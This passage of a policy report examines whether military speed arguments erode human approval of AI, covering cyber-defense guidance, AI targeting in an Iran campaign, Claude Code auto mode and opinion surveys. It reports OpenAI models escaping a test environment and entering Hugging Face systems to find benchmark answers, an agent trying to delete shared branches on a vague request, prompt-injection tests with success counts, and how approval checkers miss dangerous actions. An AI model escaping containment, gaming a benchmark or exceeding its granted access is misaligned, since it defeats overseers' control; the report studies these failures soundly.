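The Australian guidance on cyber defense, published later in May, most clearly endorses machine speed. It suggests that AI could run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of defensive steps) "at machine speed" during simultaneous incidents, with humans overseeing high-impact decisions. It would limit autonomous actions to "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible" ones.

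| Text | Speed or automatic action | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Adoption of AI-enabled defensive tools | Not mentioned for these tools |
| White House cyber strategy, March 2026 | Rapid adoption of agents for defense and disruption | Not mentioned |
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Automatic limits on agents that behave unexpectedly | Required before high-impact actions |
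| Australian cyber defense guidance, May 2026 | Playbooks at machine speed, and autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible | Required for high-impact, state-changing or destructive actions |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Faster defense of federal systems and wider access to tools | Not mentioned |

The advice is partly inconsistent. Read literally, the Australian guidance both permits isolating a laptop, because the action is reversible, and requires approval for it, because it changes the state of a system. Under the joint guidance, organizations should also use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and defending a hospital's network is neither. A cautious hospital could follow both documents by using fixed rules for containment and an agent only to suggest further steps.

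Two of the six agencies are closely tied to defense. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon, and the Australian Signals Directorate is in Australia's defense portfolio. Military institutions thus contributed directly to the guidance, which advises civilian organizations to keep human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences. This counts against a simple version of the erosion claim, although the guidance is voluntary.

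### The outages of November 2026

A series of technology failures in November showed how much damage a faulty update can do. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe the main ones:

- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and other office services failed, in part because of a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.
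- On 13 November, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours.
- On 16 November, a software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November, an internal update interrupted some Apple services, and the NSA's classified internal network went down.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI agents had not caused its outage. Someone breached an unclassified CIA system, but the reporters did not connect that attack to the outages.

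The NSA case is the most relevant to cyber defense. The NSA attributed the problem to "scheduled routine maintenance". Agencies had been installing patches after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected. A source confirmed Clayton's explanation to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. His explanation is compatible with the NSA's because routine maintenance often includes patching. AI had helped find flaws in PHP, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, but Matishak reported that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw that prompted the NSA's patching.

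The outage is weak evidence about action at machine speed, because the patching came weeks after an alert and no official said that software had installed the patches without approval. It is better evidence that a defensive measure can be hard to undo. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), and the NSA has far more security expertise than a rural hospital. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites former security officials who warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime.

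Clayton appears to think the upgrades justify the disruption. He told CNN that Americans should expect more outages because the upgrades are necessary, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). He may well be right about the NSA, since three days of staggered working hours are less harmful than a foreign spy reading classified messages. A hospital would have to weigh three days without patient records against an attack that might never happen.

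Perlroth suspects that the same pressure to patch led to several of the outages. McAfee repeats a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same. The outages would then be related without sharing a technical fault, but the evidence is thin.

### When the threat favors approval

The same attackers can also be a reason to require human approval. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems to reduce friction. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it without setting off an alarm. Requiring a manager to approve each payment might have stopped the fraud. A bank facing one group of criminals could therefore sensibly let software isolate a laptop within a second but require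 a manager to approve a $40,000 transfer.

Defensive agents can also become a danger. In a statement of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models were given a hacking benchmark to complete. The models exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online AI library, to look for the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. The directorate still saw agents as potentially powerful tools for defenders, but advised organizations to give them more autonomy only as confidence and safeguards improve.

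## Human approval in practice in military targeting and civilian AI agents

During the 2026 air campaign against Iran, the US military used AI to select targets far faster than in earlier wars, and officials insisted that people still made the final decisions. In the same months Anthropic, whose Claude models helped sort the targets, was removing approval requests from its civilian coding agent. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the erosion claim. The military argument for speed is strongest in combat, yet the Pentagon says it kept human authorization there, while software developers, whose work mostly involves no enemy, were giving it up.

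A person can also approve something without really checking it, so the time and attention that go into an approval matter as much as whether anyone gives it.

### Target selection in the Iran campaign

The campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and lasted 38 days. Its main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude's main task was to summarize large numbers of intelligence reports and search them for patterns, a source told CBS News.

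Maven moves each possible target it identifies into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in a video that KTVZ, an Oregon television station, described. He said staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved each detection between them by hand.

Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time to synchronize targeting across the Middle East command had fallen from weeks to hours. The figures presumably cover different steps, and neither measures the time an officer spends deciding whether to approve a strike.

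Much of the time saved seems to come from clerical work. That time could let officers examine each target longer, or let commanders ask for more targets. Published output figures suggest that commanders used at least some of it to ask for more targets.

One improvement, faster threat warnings, had no effect on human approval because pilots still decide how to respond. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting these warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes, Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

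### Minutes per target

Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That is about one target every 86 seconds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a similar number for targets struck in that period, and says this was ten times what was possible before Maven.

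Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the program's capacity has been 5,000 targets a day since the Pentagon added large language models, according to GZERO Media (2026). Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* attributes the figure to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. That rate would mean a new target about every 17 seconds.

Officers can divide the list among themselves. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target at 1,000 targets a day, or about 3 minutes at 5,000.

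| Teams reviewing at once | 342 targets a day (campaign average) | 1,000 a day (first day) | 5,000 a day (reported capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 3.5 hours | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |

The middle row is only an illustration, because the Pentagon has not published how many people review targets or what procedure they follow. Tech Brew reported that AI apparently let about 20 people identify targets, work that took 2,000 intelligence analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That isn't an official count, and the people who identify targets may not be the ones who approve them. If 20 people approved targets, each working alone on eight-hour shifts, about seven would be on duty at a time. Each would have ten minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and two minutes at 5,000.

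The 5,000 figure also needs care because it is the number of targets the system could process in a day. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the whole campaign, a much less alarming average of 342 a day. At 5,000 a day, hitting them all would have taken less than three days.

An average can understate or overstate how much review each target received. Planners may have examined many sites months before the war, so that the first day's list needed only a last check. Or officers may have approved long lists in bundles, as Hill and Gerras warned. Whether three minutes is enough also depends on the target. An officer could probably confirm in that time that a radar station is still where it was, but not find out whether a warehouse has become a clinic since the last photograph.

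The reviewers could not have read everything the software processed, however much time they had. Pentagon staff used 20 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day during the campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A reviewer mostly sees a summary, and spending longer on it will not help if it leaves out the one report that mentions children.

### Where the time pressure comes from

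*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Time is inherently scarce in a nuclear alert because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. The scarcity is induced when superiors expect their staff to keep up with a machine.

Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza. They rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose anonymous sources said that AI had raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, mainly to make sure the target was male. Superiors also reportedly judged staff by how many targets they produced. The software reportedly made mistakes in about 10% of cases.

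These allegations come from anonymous sources and concern another country's army, but they show that a high tempo is weak evidence of how many people review targets. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,000 in about five and a half hours.

Amoroso and colleagues also describe an incentive that discourages careful review even when there is time for it. Officers will get the blame if they override the software and turn out to be wrong, but they can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation.

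Most of the known targets in Iran fit the induced kind better. The Arms Control Association counts about 1,450 industrial targets, about 1,500 linked to air defense, and over 2,000 used for command and control. Delay can be dangerous, since air defenses can shoot down pilots and mobile launchers can move. But a factory will still be there tomorrow, so the officer reviewing it is short of time mainly because a commander wants it on today's list.

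The missile defense argument, in which an officer has ten seconds to save a ship, therefore justifies very little of this speed. The better argument is Boyd's, that an enemy who loses a thousand sites in a day cannot understand events fast enough to respond. Striking that many sites requires a thousand approvals by a certain hour, which a commander can get without shortening each review by starting earlier or assigning more reviewers.

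Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for human review between a machine's recommendation and a lethal strike. The advocacy group would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and let commanders waive the rule. The five-second figure comes largely from studies of drivers resuming control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not grasp the situation, and their understanding improved with more time, up to about seven seconds.

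A minimum of five seconds would prevent some fully automatic strikes on people. It would not have changed the tempo in Iran, because one officer taking five seconds per target could approve 5,000 in seven hours. Noticing a hazard on the road is also much easier than judging whether a building is a lawful target. The group calls its number a floor and lets commanders require longer where many civilians are nearby, which is probably where the rule would be needed most.

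### The September hearing and the official position

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance.

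The witnesses' warning is informed opinion about a process they could not observe. None of them was a serving official, so no one who had run the campaign had to answer the criticism at the hearing. The panel was not neutral either, since Human Rights Watch has for more than a decade opposed removing meaningful human control over force, as it noted in June in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

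Officials had stated their position earlier in the year:

- Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*.
- Stanley wrote in May that Maven's engineers had built tools that "amplify human judgment".
- Vice President Vance told graduating Air Force cadets that military personnel must keep the final say on targets, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.

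Defense Secretary Hegseth stressed speed instead. He told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the uses of AI, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). None of these officials publicly argued that commanders should stop approving targets.

The critics' and officials' accounts are broadly compatible. Cooper's statement would be true whether an officer studied a target for an hour or glanced at it for 20 seconds. Manson accepts that commanders make the final call, but she told GZERO Media that the speed of the process is eroding their ability to cross-check.

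Knowing how long reviewers spend on each target and what share of AI recommendations they reject would help a great deal in showing how human approval works in practice, but neither figure is public. The Pentagon may not have complete records either. Asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what legislators should ask defense officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

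The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, the month the campaign began, according to a congressional watchdog's review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Three House members from both parties introduced a bill in July to keep people in charge of lethal force. It would subject any intentional lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The "or" weakens the requirement considerably, since an officer could comply by supervising a weapon without approving its targets.

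The bill's other main requirement, which is more demanding, is that commanders verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. Reviewers would then have more to go on than the machine's own summary. If each check took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets a day would take 250 hours, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking 5,000 a day would take about 156 people, far fewer than the 2,000 analysts of 2003. Independent checking therefore looks compatible with a fast campaign if the Pentagon is willing to staff it.

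### Approval requests in Claude Code

Developers of civilian agents publish much more about approval than the Pentagon does. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Its original default setting required the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file, which is human authorization in the strict sense.

Many users gave up manual approval as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarizes a February 2026 Anthropic study. In the study's text, reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic attributed the gradual rise to a "steady accumulation of trust".

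The same users kept paying attention. As they gained experience, their rate of interrupting the agent rose from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9%, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. In military terms, experienced programmers moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. This weakens the comparison, because such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it.

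Claude Code users who were still asked for permission nearly always gave it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% by August 2026. About half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

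A high acceptance rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer should accept 97% of them. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

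Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that the checker had allowed, so using both would have caught 943, less than one percentage point more than the checker alone.

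The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own files are at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. But real programmers could do much better than a 13.6% refusal rate and still miss most dangerous commands. The decline over a session is also consistent with fatigue.

People are much more critical when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste and not danger. But they give some reason to doubt that a manager will approve a sixty-step plan with one click, because a person who sees one plan in an hour may read it more carefully than the fiftieth request of the day.

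### What replaced the requests

Anthropic's substitute is called auto mode. As Anthropic describes it, the agent's actions pass through these steps:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the current project go ahead without a check, because programmers can easily see and undo such edits.
2. A second AI model gives a quick yes or no to almost everything else, such as running a command or contacting a website. It leans toward blocking.
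3. If the quick check objects, the model reasons about the action at more length and decides whether the user authorized it.
4. If the answer is still no, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, manual approval returns.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

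Auto mode therefore changes human authorization. The user authorizes a task in ordinary words, and a machine determines which actions that authorization covers.

Auto mode also fails most often at that decision. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the checker let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

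Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who examines every action, and advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. The company's case for auto mode therefore depends on most users being careless. The experiment suggests that most Claude Code users are, but a finance department where two people sign every large payment may not be.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

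OpenAI's use of approval has varied by product. Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025, asked users to confirm significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Codex, its coding agent, has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. In a test Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, outside evaluators hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. The attacks succeeded 42 times in 720 attempts against an OpenAI model in Auto-review mode and 137 times in Full Access mode, so the reviewing software stopped most of the attacks that would succeed in Full Access mode.

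None of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But Claude models also resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the checker's effectiveness. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, and both companies have newer models.

### Dates of the civilian and military changes

If military directives caused programmers to stop approving actions, the directives should have come first.

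| Date | Military and national policy | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | |
| August to December 2025 | | Anthropic's own staff intervene less often |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | | Study finds more automatic approval among experienced users |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth's "Speed Wins" strategy | |
| 28 February 2026 | Iran campaign begins | |
| 24 March 2026 | | Auto mode appears as a preview |
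| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | |
| 10 July 2026 | | Auto mode becomes generally available |
| 14 August 2026 | | Auto mode becomes the default on most individual and team plans |
| Late October 2026 | | Auto mode begins to become the default in most Claude apps |

Users were already approving fewer agent actions before either 2026 directive. Inside Anthropic, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The agent's improvement can explain this decline, which happened too early to be a result of Hegseth's strategy.

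The default changed after both directives, so some military influence on it is possible but unlikely. Anthropic introduced auto mode (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) about two weeks after it sued the Pentagon over its right to keep limits on military use. At the time, according to CBS News, its terms for government customers required humans to make any decision on military targets. A company following the Pentagon's lead on human control would probably not have sued it just before making this change.

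Anthropic's two positions are easy to reconcile if the need for approval depends on how serious a mistake would be, since a wrong strike cannot be undone, while a wrong edit to a file can be reversed in a minute.

The dates rule out less than they seem to, because talk of an AI race and the older military argument for fast decisions were both common well before September 2025. A programmer could have been influenced by either without reading a directive.

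### Fatigue, convenience and output

People mostly cited tedium as their reason for dropping approval. Anthropic wrote of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a profile of customers, engineers "hated babysitting approval prompts". When Anthropic launched auto mode, it explained that the old default kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

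A programmer who gets 200 approval requests a day and spends ten seconds on each would lose about 33 minutes. The greater loss comes when they go to lunch, because the agent stops at its first request and does no more work until they return.

Companies also wanted more output. According to Anthropic, business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though enthusiastic users probably adopted it first and would have produced more anyway. Nuro, which adopted auto mode for its research and engineering teams, runs agents overnight and reviews the results in the morning. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since an agent that works for hours uses the model more than one that keeps stopping.

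Auto mode uses extra computing power for every action it checks, and Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code users for it, so the motive was apparently not to save money on the checks themselves.

The remaining reason is safety, because people were catching so few dangerous commands. This is the most serious of the arguments, and it doesn't depend on military competition. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's researchers made a related argument against regulations that would require approval of every action, saying such rules would create friction without making anyone safer.

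None of these explanations mentions China, a race between countries or decision advantage. Companies choose what they publish, and one that sells to programmers would have little reason to cite a war. But the behavior of Kai, an engineer in the customer profile, also fits the commercial explanation. He uses auto mode for all his own coding and switches back to reviewing each item when Claude's work will reach other teams. He approves more of the work himself when a mistake would do more harm, as the confinement claim predicts.

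Competition between companies probably pushes in the same direction. Once Codex offers Auto-review, a rival that still requires approval for every command looks slow. This pressure could weaken human authorization considerably, even without military arguments for speed.

Comparing programmers at defense contractors with similar programmers elsewhere would be a better test, but Anthropic's published figures do not separate the two groups.

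Evidence for the erosion claim might also be found in the Pentagon's own offices. Stanley reported in May that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 agents for work such as searching the US Code, but gave no figures on how many of those agents act without approval. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that as AI spreads through both office and combat systems, it becomes normal and may reduce human consideration in favor of speed. Erosion could plausibly happen this way, since the same officer might use one tool for targets and another for travel forms.

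### Coding and other civilian work

Removing human approvals carries unusually little risk in programming, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files, test changes before using them and can often undo a mistake within minutes. They also tend to understand what the agent is doing. An office worker who lets an agent send emails has none of these protections and cannot take back a message once a client has read it.

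Much of the coding work also keeps a human approval at the end. At Adobe, agents build and check product pages unattended. Engineers no longer approve the steps in between, but they still review the finished changes. An accounting department that followed Singapore's advice could likewise have a manager approve only the final transfer, without losing any authorization that matters. The coding data offers little support for going further and letting the agent make the transfer without approval because it prepares payments well.

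Anthropic has nonetheless extended auto mode beyond Claude Code, announcing on 22 October that most Claude apps would use it by default on individual and team plans. The company said the tests had helped it strengthen auto mode across its products, but its published safety figures cover only Claude Code. Enterprise customers were to get notice before their default changed.

The finding that human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands would be weak support for removing an officer's approval of military targets, though a general who wanted to remove it might eventually cite the figure. Auto mode mainly checks whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for, which it can do by reading the user's messages. An officer reviewing a target has to find out whether the software has identified the building correctly, and the answer may not be in any message or database the software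 can read.

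## Surveys and experiments on race framing and human control

Most people have never used a coding agent, so the fall in approvals among programmers is weak evidence of what the wider public expects. Pollsters have asked the public directly about weapons, medicine, hiring, shopping and personal agents, and most people want a person to keep the final say in nearly all of these areas. To find out whether the military argument for speed has weakened that preference, pollsters would have to repeat the same question over several years, or researchers would have to present the argument to some people and not to others.

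### Weapons

The share of Americans who want human control of lethal force depends a good deal on the question. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted among 2,200 adults on 6–8 March, included two versions. When asked whether decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment", 75% agreed and 11% disagreed. When asked whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, "without a human making the final decision", 57% said no and 29% said yes. Only the second version requires a person to approve each killing, so support was higher for human oversight in general than for human authorization.

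Other polls from early 2026 found larger majorities for human authorization. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reported that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. During the fifth week of the Iran conflict, Fox News found that 93% of voters wanted a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, while 7% would leave it to AI alone. Yet about four in ten voters in the same poll were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Roughly three in ten must have given both answers, which suggests that many people think a weapon can be "autonomous" even if a human approves the strike.

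*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed international survey. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, to rate the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The least popular use in every country was a defense system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89, and people elsewhere were lukewarm about it rather than in favor of a ban.

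Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher on average, a stronger association than for hawkish views on foreign policy. The researchers interpret this as everyday experience of AI shaping opinions about military AI. The erosion claim implies influence in the opposite direction, and a survey taken at a single time cannot show which direction is right.

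### Medicine, hiring and personal agents

People also want human involvement in civilian decisions. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a person. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. Many people evidently want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, or do not believe the premise.

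Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% would not allow AI to be used at all. The researchers surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 through a non-random online panel and weighted the answers to match the population.

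YouGov came closest to asking about approval for personal agents. In a survey of 1,287 US adults on 4 December 2025, 68% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without reviewing each action. Four days later, it asked a separate sample of 1,187 how far they trusted AI to "go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions", and 18% expressed trust while 53% expressed distrust. Taken literally, reviewing each action is stricter than Singapore's advice, which reserves approval for serious or hard-to-reverse steps. It is also far stricter than what experienced Claude Code users do, though they have often chosen the tool and understand its work.

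### Payments

Surveys about shopping agents give the most varied results. The market research firm Gartner (2026) ran its own survey, and trade publications reported the others. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* (2026) covered a survey by Ipsos, Chain Store Age covered one by Visa, and ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) covered one by Croud.

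| Survey | Respondents | Permission in question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, January 2026 | 322 US consumers | AI makes the purchase decision | At most 11% willing, even for cheap household goods |
| Ipsos, February 2026 | 1,500 US adults | An agent chooses and buys without approval | 27% of Gen Z willing, 4% of Gen X and younger Boomers |
| Visa | Consumers | AI spends any amount without approval | Six in ten unwilling |
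| Croud, August 2026 | Over 2,000 US consumers | AI buys something without approval of that transaction | 69% willing |

Much of the difference between Gartner's 11% and Croud's 69% seven months later comes from the questions, so the two figures don't show that demand for approval collapsed. Gartner asked about letting AI choose the product, whereas Croud's 69% includes people who would let AI reorder dish soap and nothing else.

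People are also more willing to let an agent shop for them if they can return what it buys. Retail Dive reports that about a third of American millennials would let an agent spend up to $250, rising to 42% if they could return the purchase within seven days. This fits the pattern in coding and cyber defense, where people delegate reversible actions more readily.

### The missing trend

Each of these surveys measured opinion only once, so they cannot show erosion. The closest thing to a repeated question comes from the Rutgers project. In Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, which surveyed 1,728 state residents in the summer of 2025, between 7% and 9% said AI should make final decisions on loans, parole, medical priority, admissions or hiring. The national figure a year later was similar, at below 10%, but comparing one state with the whole country does not establish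 a trend.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better instrument, with two surveys of largely the same 1,300 or so Americans. The first ran in February and March, before President Trump signed NSPM-11, and the second ran in June and July, after he had signed it. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. None of the repeated questions concerned human approval. Even if one had, few respondents would have heard of the memorandum, so a change in their answers could have had many other causes.

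Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly, from 31% in 2025 to 27%. People who trust companies less would presumably want AI agents to ask for approval more often, but they may still click past the requests when they are busy.

### Does talk of a race change opinions?

Many Americans accept the premise of a race. In June 2026, 43% told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

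Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider American leadership important. If this belief weakened the wish for human control, Republicans should want it less than Democrats do, but in the ITIF poll, 81% of each party wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. In the Fox News poll, Republicans were more comfortable than Democrats with autonomous weapons, by 52% to 27%. The parties differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test, but it gives no sign that caring about the race makes people want less human approval.

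Poll answers can change when a question mentions a rival. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinion shifted when the question assumed that another country was working on them. The effect seems weaker for regulation. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of Chinese leadership softened support for restrictions on AI development, though only a minority still favored rapid development. In an April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead.

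All three polls are about developing or regulating AI, not about approving what it does.

An experiment by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested race arguments through random assignment. All participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short articles:

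- A senior security official urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements, one favoring more investment in military AI and one favoring cooperation with China. The official's argument made little difference, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%.

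This is mild evidence against the theory that arms-race rhetoric easily changes minds. But even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of adding arguments about a race rather than introducing the idea. The experiment is also old, and it measured support for investment and cooperation, not for human control.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed people in seven countries AI policies with randomly varied features and found that they generally preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation. Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities have registered a trial, *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, that uses the example of AI traffic management to test whether seeing a conflict between efficiency, safety and privacy changes people's priorities. Neither of these newer experiments compares describing AI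 as a race with describing it in economic or neutral terms. A test of the erosion claim would also need to measure which actions people would let a civilian agent take without approval, and none of these studies did.

### How well people review advice from AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice from AI. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

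Among people with the least background in AI, 20% switched their answers after advice from AI. The figure rose to 25% for people who knew a little more, then fell to 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who knew enough to trust AI but not enough to recognize its limits. People who had done well in practice rounds switched less often.

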